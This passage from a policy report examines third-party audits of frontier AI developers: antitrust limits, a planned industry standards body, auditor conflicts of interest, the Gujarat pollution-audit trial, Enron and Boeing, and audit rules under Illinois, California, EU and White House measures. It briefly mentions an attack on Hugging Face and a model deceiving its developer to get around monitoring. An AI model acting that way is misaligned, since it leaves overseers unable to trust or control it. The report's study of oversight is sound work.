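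It would also create a conflict of interest. If B reviews A and finds A's safeguards inadequate, B may be able to justify relaxing its own, which would save it money. A reviewer could therefore gain from an unfairly harsh finding as well as from a lenient one. The simplest fix is to forbid companies from using their own reviews to invoke these clauses, and to require an independent auditor to confirm that the rival's safeguards are weaker.

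### Whether competition law stands in the way

US antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts automatically condemn some agreements, such as those to fix prices, and judge others by weighing their benefits and harms to competition. Arguing that an agreement protects public safety is a poor defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous structures.

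A review like the one described above looks fairly safe under these rules. B tells A that A's biology test only measures knowledge of microbiology, and A remains free to launch. The legal danger comes mostly from other information the companies might share. If the documents included launch dates or prices, the companies could use the review to avoid competing. Requiring B's approval before A can launch would be even riskier.

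OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in September that OpenAI saw no need for an antitrust waiver to coordinate with Anthropic and Google on safety, Claims Journal reported. The three companies had already been talking for several weeks. Google nevertheless endorsed a bill that would create an exemption, saying in a statement published by Senator Jim Banks's office (2026) that the bill would give the industry "clear rules of the road".

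Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* sets out the case for an antitrust exemption. It describes company lawyers who hesitate to let researchers contact researchers at other firms. In late 2024, federal agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, and getting an opinion from them often takes months. The Frontier Model Forum's director testified that antitrust concerns had kept its members from even discussing how to counter distillation. New guidance from the agencies would help, but it would not stop a private company from suing.

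The article is not neutral, because its writers developed an earlier proposal of this kind through the Law Reform Institute, which advised the bill's sponsors. It has good evidence that lawyers are cautious but less evidence on whether courts would punish a modest exchange of safety information. Its case is strongest for agreements to delay models. If three developers agree to hold back their products, they restrict supply, and a court might condemn that automatically. OpenAI's position is reasonable for reviews of safety plans but much less so for joint pauses.

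Senators Banks and Adam Schiff introduced the bill, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), in July. It would let companies exchange information and "assistance", which includes staff, to deal with six kinds of risk, including weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control over AI, theft of models by hostile states and AI that improves itself dangerously. Companies could also agree to delay or limit the training, testing or release of AI if they first notified the Justice Department in writing.

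A peer review of the biology claim would qualify under the bill, since its permitted purposes include "evaluating" and "testing" such risks. A review of a whole safety framework might not, because some topics, such as flattering deluded users, are outside the six risks unless they lead to one of them. The companies would have to prove that they acted in good faith and that no more than an "insubstantial part" of their conduct served another purpose. The receiving company would also need internal controls on how it used the information, which in practice means something like a clean team.

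The provision on joint delays deserves more scrutiny than the one on sharing information. The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026) from Senator Adam Schiff's office lists price-fixing, dividing up markets and boycotts as still illegal, but the bill's clause on this refers only to the exchange of information and assistance. The gap may matter little, because companies that agreed a delay in order to raise prices would still fail the test of purpose. However, the bill also exempts the companies' notices from public disclosure, so customers might never learn that competitors had agreed to hold a product back. The Attorney General could ask a court to stop a delay that was likely to increase the risks overall.

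Congress may not settle the question soon. Earlier in the year, senators secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill, as Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. In mid-September, Claims Journal described the odds of any AI proposal passing by the end of 2026 as slim. Even if the exemption passes, it will not bind competition authorities abroad, and all of these companies sell in Europe.

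### The planned standards body

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic may soon have a permanent body for such reviews. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American AI standards body in July 2026. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that the companies were discussing one before Dario Amodei publicly called in September for them to coordinate on testing and auditing. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the work on 15 September.

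Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to create a body tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that it would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. The companies based the plan on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices American brokerage firms.

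FINRA has powers that the planned body may lack. Brokers who deal with the public must generally belong to it, and it can fine them or bar them from the business. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, supervises it and approves most of its rules. The three developers first wanted federal oversight too, but according to Stan that plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. Nobody has yet said how the planned body could punish a member that broke its rules. Without penalties, it could resemble Responsible Care more than FINRA or INPO. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that effective outside assessment also requires measurement standards and an obligation to fix the faults assessors find.

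Critics of such bodies also worry that established companies will use them to keep out newcomers, as happened at a fire-safety association in 1980. American makers of steel electrical conduit wanted to stop the association from approving plastic conduit in its electrical code, so they recruited 230 people to join and vote at its annual meeting. The proposal to approve plastic conduit lost by four votes. The Supreme Court later refused to exempt such conduct from antitrust liability.

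Three leading developers could do something similar more quietly. They might require tests that only a company with hundreds of safety staff can run, or treat publicly releasing a model's weights as inherently unsafe, which would hurt competitors that give their models away. Large customers and insurers might then insist on the body's approval, which would make a voluntary standard a condition of doing business.

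The charge is weaker if the rules apply only to the most capable models. Any company that can afford to train one can afford a serious safety programme, and a dangerous model is just as dangerous when a small company makes it. The companies could also give outsiders most of the votes, admit any frontier developer on equal terms and let rejected applicants appeal to someone independent. They have not said publicly whether they will do any of this.

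Incumbents could also use the body to keep standards low for themselves. If it certifies auditors, the three founding companies will have a say in who is qualified to inspect them. An auditor that had just published a damaging report on one of them would need that company to support it, or at least not oppose it, to keep its licence.

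## Who pays the auditor, and who checks the auditor

Even with no say over an auditor's licence, a developer can influence the auditor's findings, because it usually chooses the auditor, pays the fee and decides whether to rehire the firm. Brundage and colleagues say payment should never depend on the result, but that this is not enough because the auditor may still want next year's contract. If an auditor earns $500,000 a year from a developer and hopes to keep the work for five more years, a damaging report puts $2.5 million at risk. The auditor may lose nothing by being lenient, because outsiders can't see the evidence it overlooked.

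The developer can also shop around for a lenient auditor. If it talks to five firms, and each has an independent 20% chance of being lenient enough to suit it, the chance that at least one is lenient enough is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%.

An auditor that refuses payment still needs the developer to give it access. METR acknowledged that its reliance on good relations with companies had affected how it designed its *Frontier Risk Report*. For example, it offered participants a "silent exit option". It also had to judge which of the companies' redactions mattered, and the public version leaves out some colourful evidence for the report's main claims without noting the omission. A wish to be invited back could easily affect small decisions like these, though none of this shows that METR softened its conclusions.

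### A trial with polluting factories

The best evidence on whether changing who pays and checks auditors makes them more honest comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the most polluting plants there have had to submit an annual report from a certified auditor, who measures their air and water pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's regulator to test a reformed system, randomly assigning about half of 473 plants to it for two years (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

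The ordinary system already had strict rules. An auditing firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could decertify firms that filed inaccurate reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind in the trial, would cost roughly 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

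| | Ordinary system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant | A central pool |
| Typical fee | 24,000 rupees | 45,000 rupees |
| Surprise re-checks that auditors knew about | None | A random 20% of readings |
| Pay for accuracy | None | In the second year, from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter of auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate half |
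| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit | 29% | About 6% |

Engineers from independent colleges returned to the plants and measured the same pollutants in the same places to find the false reports. Many auditors under the ordinary system reported figures just below the legal limit when the true figures were above it, and auditors under the reformed system were 80% less likely to do so. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the reformed one, so the improvement did not come only from attracting honest firms.

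About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the reformed plants than at the others. The dirtiest plants cut their pollution most, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for them.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. They have weaker, non-experimental evidence that paying auditors for accuracy helped in the second year. They also argue that the changes depend on one another. Without re-checks, an auditor could collect the higher fee and still take a bribe. If plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable to an auditor.

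### What carries over to AI

The trial is strong evidence that money can corrupt an audit even when the auditors are certified and can lose their licences. That probably applies to AI too, though the reforms would be harder to copy.

Re-checks worked in Gujarat because two engineers with the same instruments should get nearly the same reading. Honest AI auditors could disagree about whether a model gives novices "meaningful uplift", so paying them to match each other might reward conformity instead of accuracy. Re-checks would work better on questions with definite answers, such as whether the developer ran a test, whether the transcripts support the reported score, and whether the tested model is the one on sale.

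There are also far fewer companies to audit. If each of the six developers in the White House accord had one audit a year, re-checking 20% of them would mean repeating about one audit a year, too few to show which auditors are reliable. A supervisor could instead re-check 20% of the findings in every audit. If 29 of an auditor's 100 findings were false, as in Gujarat, a random sample of 20 would almost certainly include at least one false finding. If only two were false, the sample would miss both about 64% of the time, so the supervisor should always re-check the most important findings as well.

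A plant in Gujarat that refused an audit risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity. Roughly 30% still filed no report in a given year, some because they were exempt or had closed. An AI developer in a voluntary scheme can turn away an auditor it dislikes. The researchers also raised the money for the central pool themselves, so the trial does not show that companies would pay into one.

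### How audits failed at Enron and Boeing

Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five largest accounting firms, audited the energy company Enron, which inflated its profits and hid debts through partnerships that its own finance staff ran. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $52 million, more than half of it for work other than the audit. Carl Bass, a member of the internal Andersen group that ruled on difficult accounting questions, objected to several of Enron's practices. In early 2001, after Enron complained about him, Andersen took him off matters involving Enron. That November Enron admitted to overstating its profits by nearly $600 million since 1997, and in December it went bankrupt.

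Andersen's internal check failed because the firm let a valuable client decide who carried it out. An AI auditor could fail in the same way, even with excellent reviewers, if the partner who manages the client can overrule or replace them.

The failure at Boeing involved the US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) practice of letting manufacturers' employees do much of its certification work. In Boeing's 2016 internal survey of its employees in this role, 39% of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure. While developing the 737 MAX, Boeing increased the planned power of a system that could automatically push the aircraft's nose down to about four times the original level. The Transportation Department's inspector general later found that key FAA certification engineers had not known about the change. Faulty readings from a single sensor set off the system in each of two crashes,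 in 2018 and 2019, that together killed 346 people.

The FAA depended on Boeing to tell it when the aircraft no longer matched the design the FAA had assessed. An AI auditor's assessment can become outdated in the same way when a developer changes a model or filter, so auditors need their own access to the record of changes.

### Who funds the auditors of 2026

METR is funded mainly by donations. Its supporters include the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, people from the trading firm Jane Street and the UK AI Security Institute, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommends it for funding. It also earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. METR's head, Elizabeth Barnes, says this is to protect its independence and the public's trust.

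METR does accept free use of developers' models, which it calls "significant free tokens". OpenAI's credits for the Hugging Face inquiry alone were worth about as much as an entire basic audit might cost. Credits are less tempting than cash because they can't be used to pay salaries, but an evaluator that plans its research around them would be hurt by losing them. A charitable fund could buy the tokens instead.

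METR's ban on donations from employees does not mention investors. Jaan Tallinn, the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Eric Schmidt, who co-founded Schmidt Sciences, also invested. Readers of METR's reviews of Anthropic should know about the connection, though it is not evidence that either man has influenced METR's work.

AVERI, which campaigns for audits, is less strict about donors. Kahn reported in January that it had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted. Brundage writes in *The Launch of AVERI* that its donors include current and former employees of frontier developers, though no executives, and that five developers have offered it free use of their models. He told Kahn that these employees "know where the bodies are buried" and want more accountability. Another donor, the AI Underwriting Company, insures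 AI products and writes standards for them, so it would benefit if audits became common. No donor provides most of AVERI's money. These ties would matter more if AVERI sold audits, but it plans only pilot projects.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, thinks evaluators should charge for their work, and generally asks its clients to pay a fair market price (*Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest*, 2025). It refuses payment that depends on the outcome, and takes no grants or investments from organisations it evaluates. Staff with a financial interest in a company take no part in evaluating it.

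Apollo used to rely on charitable funding, such as the $2,178,700 grant described in Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research General Support*. In January 2026 it announced that it was becoming a for-profit company with a stated public purpose (Apollo Research, 2026). It raised money from venture investors and set up a team to sell safety products, starting with tools that monitor AI agents. It also reserved board seats for independent directors who are allowed to put its mission ahead of other considerations.

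Apollo's products create a conflict of interest that its published rules do not clearly resolve. A developer could buy Apollo's monitoring tools and then ask Apollo to evaluate the developer's monitoring. Excluding a few employees from the evaluation would not help, because the whole company would gain from a good result. Apollo could avoid the problem by publishing a list of its customers and declining to assess their monitoring.

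Large commercial firms have many other clients, so they can more easily afford to lose a developer's business. But some of them also help developers sell their products. In 2024 PwC became the first reseller of OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise. In December 2025 Accenture, which Anthropic now names among its outside evaluators, announced a partnership to sell services built on Claude and train about 30,000 of its staff to use it. A firm with such a partnership could have more to lose from a critical report than METR does.

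### The charge that auditors and developers are too close

Some White House officials and AI executives think the established evaluators are too close to the top AI companies, according to *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026). Critics also point to evaluators' links with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long worried about AI catastrophes. One of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An Anthropic employee recently left to work at METR.

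METR's spokesperson replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended, which is a fairly good answer for that investigation but not for any future work on OpenAI. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people from frontier labs are well suited to evaluating models. That explains why the ties exist, but it doesn't make them harmless.

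The ties could bias findings in either direction. An auditor who has worried about AI catastrophe for years may be too quick to see danger, and one with friends at Anthropic may be reluctant to fault their work. METR's written disagreements with Anthropic are some evidence against simple favouritism, but they can't show what an outsider would have concluded. A developer could test for bias by giving the same evidence to a second team with no links to the movement, such as academics from another field of safety engineering.

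Auditors who work inside a company may become even closer to it. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors with a badge, a desk and an invitation to Friday drinks find it hard to criticise people who have almost become friends. The legal scholar Lilian Edwards called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". But Chiodo thinks auditors need access to people more than anything else, so keeping them out of the office would make their work worse. One compromise is to rotate the embedded auditors and have a colleague who has never worked there sign the final report.

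### How well the remedies would work

Disclosure takes little effort and could start immediately. In December 2025 a group of evaluators, including METR and AVERI, founded the AI Evaluator Forum, whose first standard requires members to disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on a client. But readers may not know how far to discount a conflicted auditor's findings. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, advisers helped people estimate the value of a jar of coins. Some advisers were paid more when the estimates were high. They exaggerated more when they had to disclose this, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough.

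A cooling-off period makes people wait before moving between a developer and its auditor. It reduces the temptation to please a future employer, but keeps scarce experts from this work while their knowledge becomes outdated. Brundage and colleagues suggest that recent employees could do narrow technical work under a lead auditor who owns no shares in the company. Former employees can't always sell their shares at short notice, because many frontier developers are private. Having them audit a rival developer would not remove the conflict of interest, because a harsh report on the rival might raise the value of their shares.

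Other kinds of auditing commonly limit how much of a firm's income can come from any one client, typically to 10% or 15% of its annual fees. A firm that audited only the six developers in the accord, for equal fees, would get 16.7% of its income from each and exceed both limits. Under a 15% limit, a firm charging one developer $500,000 would need total fees of at least $3.3 million. Brundage and colleagues think AI may need a higher limit. A strict limit would favour large firms, including those that resell developers' products.

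Pooled fees deal with the conflict more directly. If every developer paid into a fund that someone else controlled, no auditor would lose income by upsetting one of them. A levy of 0.1% on $10 billion of revenue would raise $10 million, enough for 20 basic audits at $500,000 each. But if the developers' own standards body ran the fund, auditors would still depend on the companies as a group.

Duflo and colleagues cite a study of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. Insurers, rather than AI companies, could pay the auditors, since an insurer loses money when it underestimates a risk. But an insurer cares mainly about losses it has to cover. If a policy pays at most $1 billion and a disaster causes $100 billion of damage,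 the insurer bears only 1% of the cost. Brundage and colleagues do not recommend a particular payment model, but wanted progress on alternatives by the end of 2026.

If a third party assigned auditors, developers could not shop for a lenient one. Purely random assignment makes little sense when only a few teams can test for biological weapons or deception, and a developer may have a fair objection to a particular firm. A regulator could list three qualified firms, let the developer strike one for a stated conflict, and choose at random from the rest. The developer would also have to give the chosen firm access, because withholding it would defeat the purpose of the assignment.

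Accreditation can keep out incompetent firms. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the White House accord does not define who may conduct an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from stricter rules, but the accord does leave these points undefined. Brundage and colleagues propose certificates at several levels, with extra qualifications in fields such as biosecurity. The auditors in Gujarat had certificates too, so accreditation also needs re-checks and a realistic threat of losing the licence.

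Legal liability could deter careless audits, but it works badly when the possible harm far exceeds what the auditor can pay. A firm with $10 million in assets and insurance can pay only 1% of a $1 billion loss. It may therefore refuse to audit the most dangerous systems, where outside checks would be most useful. Developers could also sue if an unfavourable report damaged their share price. Brundage and colleagues favour a narrow legal protection for good-faith work that still leaves someone responsible for any harm. Such a law could protect auditors from developers' suits over honest findings while keeping them liable for statements they knew were false.

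### An auditor of auditors

After Enron's collapse, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit body that inspects the firms that audit public companies and can fine them or bar them from those audits. Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI, with standards that governments approve and salaries high enough to attract experts. To keep it independent, they would draw many of its board members from outside both the AI and auditing industries, diversify its funding, and possibly let several governments appoint members.

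There is reasonable evidence that inspections improve financial audits. Some countries blocked the PCAOB from inspecting their auditors. In 2016, the accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux compared these auditors with ones the board could inspect. He found that those open to inspection were more likely to report serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls and doubts about whether clients would survive. Inspection access was not random, so other differences between countries may explain part of the gap.

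Inspections have not made financial audits consistently reliable. In 2023 the PCAOB found that auditors had too little evidence for their opinions in 46% of the audits it reviewed, although it had chosen many of them because they looked risky. Supervisors can also be compromised. In 2019 KPMG paid $50 million to settle charges that included using leaked lists of the audits the PCAOB planned to inspect. Former PCAOB employees who had joined KPMG helped it get the lists. A supervisor for AI would need cooling-off periods for its own staff and should keep what it will re-check secret until the auditor has finished.

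A new supervisor may take years to set up. In the meantime, Brundage and colleagues want companies, charities, investors and insurers to pay for public assessments of auditors' work, including tests of whether two auditors given the same evidence reach the same conclusion. Developers could allow such tests now by giving a second auditor the same access as the first.

### Whether there are enough auditors

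In January, Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on evaluating the safety of frontier AI. METR had 21 to 50 staff and Apollo had 15 to 20. The UK AI Security Institute had over 100 technical staff, but they cannot all leave government to become private auditors.

These numbers are probably enough for basic audits of the leading developers, but not for continuous, in-depth ones. In November Apollo Research described a pilot in which six evaluators worked with OpenAI for four months. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover four kinds of risk: misuse, unintended behaviour, poor information security and social harms such as addiction. If monitoring one kind of risk at one developer takes six people, covering all four at six developers would take 144, a large part of the existing workforce. Re-checks and a supervisor would take more people.

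Chiodo wants the audit team to match the development team role for role, which would take even more people. This seems excessive for checking whether managers followed a procedure, but sensible for judging how a company trained its model. Brundage told Kahn that accountants, security testers, AI safety researchers and academics could form "dream teams". He and his co-authors also suggest training graduate students and other academics to do some of the work.

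People who understand how frontier models are trained are much harder to find than accountants or security testers, and developers pay them very well. Barnes says METR has to compete directly with the labs for staff. AVERI's target of $13 million for 14 people over two years works out at about $460,000 per person per year, including all other costs. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Apollo Research is hiring across Watcher product engineering*, Apollo called a lack of staff the main obstacle to its monitoring research.

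As their December deadline approaches, the six companies in the White House accord will compete for the same few audit teams. This could help the best auditors stay independent, because a firm with other developers waiting can afford to lose a client. It also gives weaker firms a chance to win work, since a developer with a deadline may hire whoever is available.

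## What laws and government pledges require

Nearly every outside check described so far happened because a developer agreed to it. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028, and the European Commission can already inspect models itself. The six companies with a December deadline are keeping a voluntary promise to the White House.

| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 and AB 1405 | EU AI Act and code of practice | White House accord |
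|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who faces an audit | Developers with revenue above $500 million whose models took more than 10²⁶ operations to train | No developer has to have one | Companies with the most capable general-purpose models, presumptively those above 10²⁵ operations | Six signatories |
| Who does it | A competent third party with no financial interest in the developer | Auditors on a state register | Qualified outside evaluators; the Commission or experts it appoints | An "independent external auditor or evaluator" |
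| Against what | The law's duties, including the company's own framework | Standards that working groups have yet to write | The risks listed in the code; the duties in the Act | Whether the company's controls work as intended |
| With what access | All materials "reasonably necessary" | For the standards to settle | Under the code, adequate access and time; for the Commission, the model and its source code | Unspecified |
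| What the public sees | A summary and a redacted report within 30 days | For the standards to settle | Summaries, where they help to reduce risk | Nothing required |
| What follows a failure | Fines of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | Unregistered firms may not offer audits | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; orders to restrict or withdraw a model | A board committee is to see that faults are fixed |
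| From when | 1 January 2028 | Reported as enacted in 2026 | Duties from August 2025, Commission powers from August 2026 | Auditors hired by 31 December 2026 |

None of the American measures in the table lets anyone stop a release.

### Illinois audits the company's own promises

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, passed the state Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). California's and New York's laws on frontier AI mainly require developers to disclose how they assess and manage risk. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois law as a shift away from relying on documents that developers write about themselves.

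The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. It counts only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. Each large developer must publish a framework for managing these risks and comply with it, and the auditor checks whether the developer has done so.

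The law requires the framework to describe how the company sets and assesses its danger thresholds, but doesn't set any thresholds itself. The review is therefore mostly about compliance, and the developer with the microbiology quiz would pass it.

The audit could extend to the developer's statements about catastrophic risk, because the section of the law it covers also bans materially false or misleading ones. If the developer announced that its model could not help a novice make a weapon, and had only the quiz to support this, the auditor would have to consider whether the announcement was misleading. The company could reply that its statement was reasonable and made in good faith, which is a defence. A cautious auditor might avoid the question, so the clause's effect on audits will depend largely on how the first few audit firms interpret it.

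The law gives auditors broad access to documents but is vague about other kinds of access. Auditors get all materials reasonably necessary for their work, including unredacted versions of the company's published documents. The company may require them to read the materials on its premises and may restrict their notes. The law doesn't mention staff interviews or access to a version of the model with its filters off, so an auditor who wants either must persuade the company that it counts as necessary material.

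The developer also chooses and pays the auditor, though the fee can't depend on the result. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other. That clearly rules out an auditor that owns shares in the developer, but it is less clear whether it rules out an auditor that resells the developer's products.

The Illinois law requires the developer to publish the audit report, with a summary, within 30 days of receiving it. The developer decides what to redact, for reasons such as trade secrets or public safety, and must describe and justify each redaction as far as those reasons allow. METR won the right to tell readers whether a company's redactions mattered to its conclusions, but the law gives auditors no such right. Under the audit provisions, even the state's attorney general, who alone can sue under the law, receives only the redacted report. A separate clause exempts officials' unredacted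 copies from public disclosure, so the drafters evidently expected officials to obtain some.

An unfavorable audit has no automatic consequence. The report must recommend improvements, but the company does not have to adopt them. The attorney general can seek a fine if the company skipped the audit, broke its own framework or made a misleading statement. The audit report could be useful evidence in such a case. The largest fine for a repeat violation is $3 million, which is less than three hours' revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion a year. The maximum EU fine for the same company would be $300 million, or 11 days' revenue.

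The first reports may also come late. The duties to have a framework and to hire an auditor both begin on 1 January 2028, and the law sets no deadline for finishing the audit. An audit of the company's first full year under its framework could not appear before 2029.

Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, as Levi and colleagues note. But the definition is narrow, and covers stolen model weights or a loss of control only if someone is hurt. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so it would qualify only if a model had deceived its developer to get around monitoring, in a way that showed materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI could have disputed whether it met that test until after the 72-hour deadline. Auditors will not directly check incident reports, because the reporting duty is in a different section of the law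 from the one they audit.

### California registers auditors and Virginia studies them

Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* (2026) lists two California bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, among the laws enacted in 2026. SB 813 calls for a state agency to convene working groups on standards for independent verification organisations, the name some states use for private bodies that check AI developers. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and bans anyone not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit. The Transparency Coalition campaigns for such laws and gave information to the legislators who wrote them, but it makes only modest claims about what they do.

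Illinois requires audits but does not license auditors. California's register of auditors could complement that law, although California does not require audits itself. OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in San Francisco, so a firm auditing them there for Illinois would probably have to join the register. California's ban on unregistered auditors could also apply to small nonprofits and academics, depending on what the state counts as an audit. If a university team had to register before publishing a test of a public chatbot, the law would reduce outside scrutiny.

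Virginia's HB 797 has also become law, but it only requires a legislative commission on technology to study and recommend how the state could license verification organisations. If the law works as intended, legislators should have a licensing bill to consider in early 2027.

### Europe can inspect a model itself

The EU's AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce "systemic" risks, but it lets them do the testing themselves. The code of practice, which companies may sign to show that they comply, goes further. Its signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test each model for dangers such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

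The code excuses a company from outside evaluation in two cases. The first is when its model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the process. This is sensible for minor updates, but the company makes the comparison itself, and a company that misjudges its model would also misjudge whether it needs outside evaluation. The second is when the company searched early and could not find a qualified evaluator. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Because so few evaluators are available, companies may often be able to use this exception in good faith.

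OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A company that does not sign still has to meet the Act's requirements, but it can argue that its own testing is enough.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and ask for access to the source code. If it finds a serious risk, it can order the company to restrict the model or take it off the European market. Outside evaluators have no such powers if a company turns them away, so the threat of an evaluation by the Commission may do more to keep companies candid than the code's rules on outside testing. Before evaluating a model, the Commission has to conclude that the company's documents are insufficient or that there is a systemic risk to investigate,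 and it needs staff who can do the work.

The Act largely exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, so it is poorly suited to incidents like the attack on Hugging Face, which mostly involved an unreleased model. The Illinois law is better suited to them because it requires developers to cover the risks of internal use in their frameworks and, normally, to send the state a summary of those risks every three months.

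### The White House accord and its deadlines

On 29 September 2026 Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI signed the White House accord. The December commitments name Musk's SpaceX in place of xAI. According to the text in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, each company should take four steps:

1. Set up internal controls that monitor what its models can do and how they behave, including in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and that stop them from hacking other systems.
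2. Give an internal team the power to check that the controls work and that the company fixes any faults.
3. Bring in an outside auditor or evaluator to assess whether the controls are "operating as intended".
4. Have an independent committee of the board receive reports from everyone involved and make sure that the company deals with the problems.

The fourth step is the most valuable, because managers find it harder to ignore an auditor who reports to independent directors. Companies on American stock exchanges already have committees of independent directors to oversee their accounts, and by law those committees hire the financial auditor. The accord does not make the new committees responsible for hiring the auditor. Directors may also be less independent at a company like Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes that elect them.

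The third step is easy to satisfy. If a developer's only protection against biological misuse were a filter that blocked any message containing the word "anthrax", an auditor could truthfully report that the filter was operating as intended. The companies have promised to meet regularly to agree on standards, which might eventually rule out such a weak safeguard.

In December the companies and the administration's AI task force set deadlines. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that each company will "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by 31 December. This differs from the auditor's job in the accord, since monitoring a model's safety could involve far more than checking controls, or almost nothing. By the same date the companies are to form their internal teams and announce a plan for the controls.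 Minimum standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim" to hold their first board reviews by then.

The accord also leaves the scope of the audit open. Desai warns that an evaluator could accept a narrow assignment and issue a favourable report that customers mistake for an endorsement of the whole system. The published commitments do not specify what the auditor may see, whether anyone outside the company will learn the result, or what happens if the board committee does nothing about a fault. A developer could satisfy these commitments with the minimalist review described earlier.

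Scribner and colleagues reported that President Trump called the accord "morally binding". It creates no new legal duties, though Mascellino notes that the signatories accept in the text that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. A signatory could still be liable under ordinary laws against deception if it told customers or investors that an independent auditor had approved its controls when none had.

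### Bills in Congress

Congress has not passed an audit requirement. In June a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act proposed twice-yearly audits of frontier developers and a three-year freeze on state laws about AI development. Unions and consumer groups objected, and House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, Tech Times reported in *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The drafters then moved the parts about frontier developers into a separate bill, Baeza Garcia reported in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026).

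The FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte introduced on 23 July with support from both parties, would require independent audits and incident reports, with duties that increase with the developer's size. One aim of the bill is to set uniform national standards and avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). OpenAI backed the bill in September. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached a vote of the full House by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

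Representative Lori Trahan, a Democratic sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, has since published a stronger version of the bill. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares it with two newer proposals, a bipartisan draft SAFE AI Act and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive, while the MONITOR Act would require a licence before each release.

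A federal law could also replace the Illinois audits, since Illinois will accept compliance with a federal measure that requires audits at least roughly as strict. The accord almost certainly would not qualify, because it requires nothing.

### Whether a government should be able to block a release

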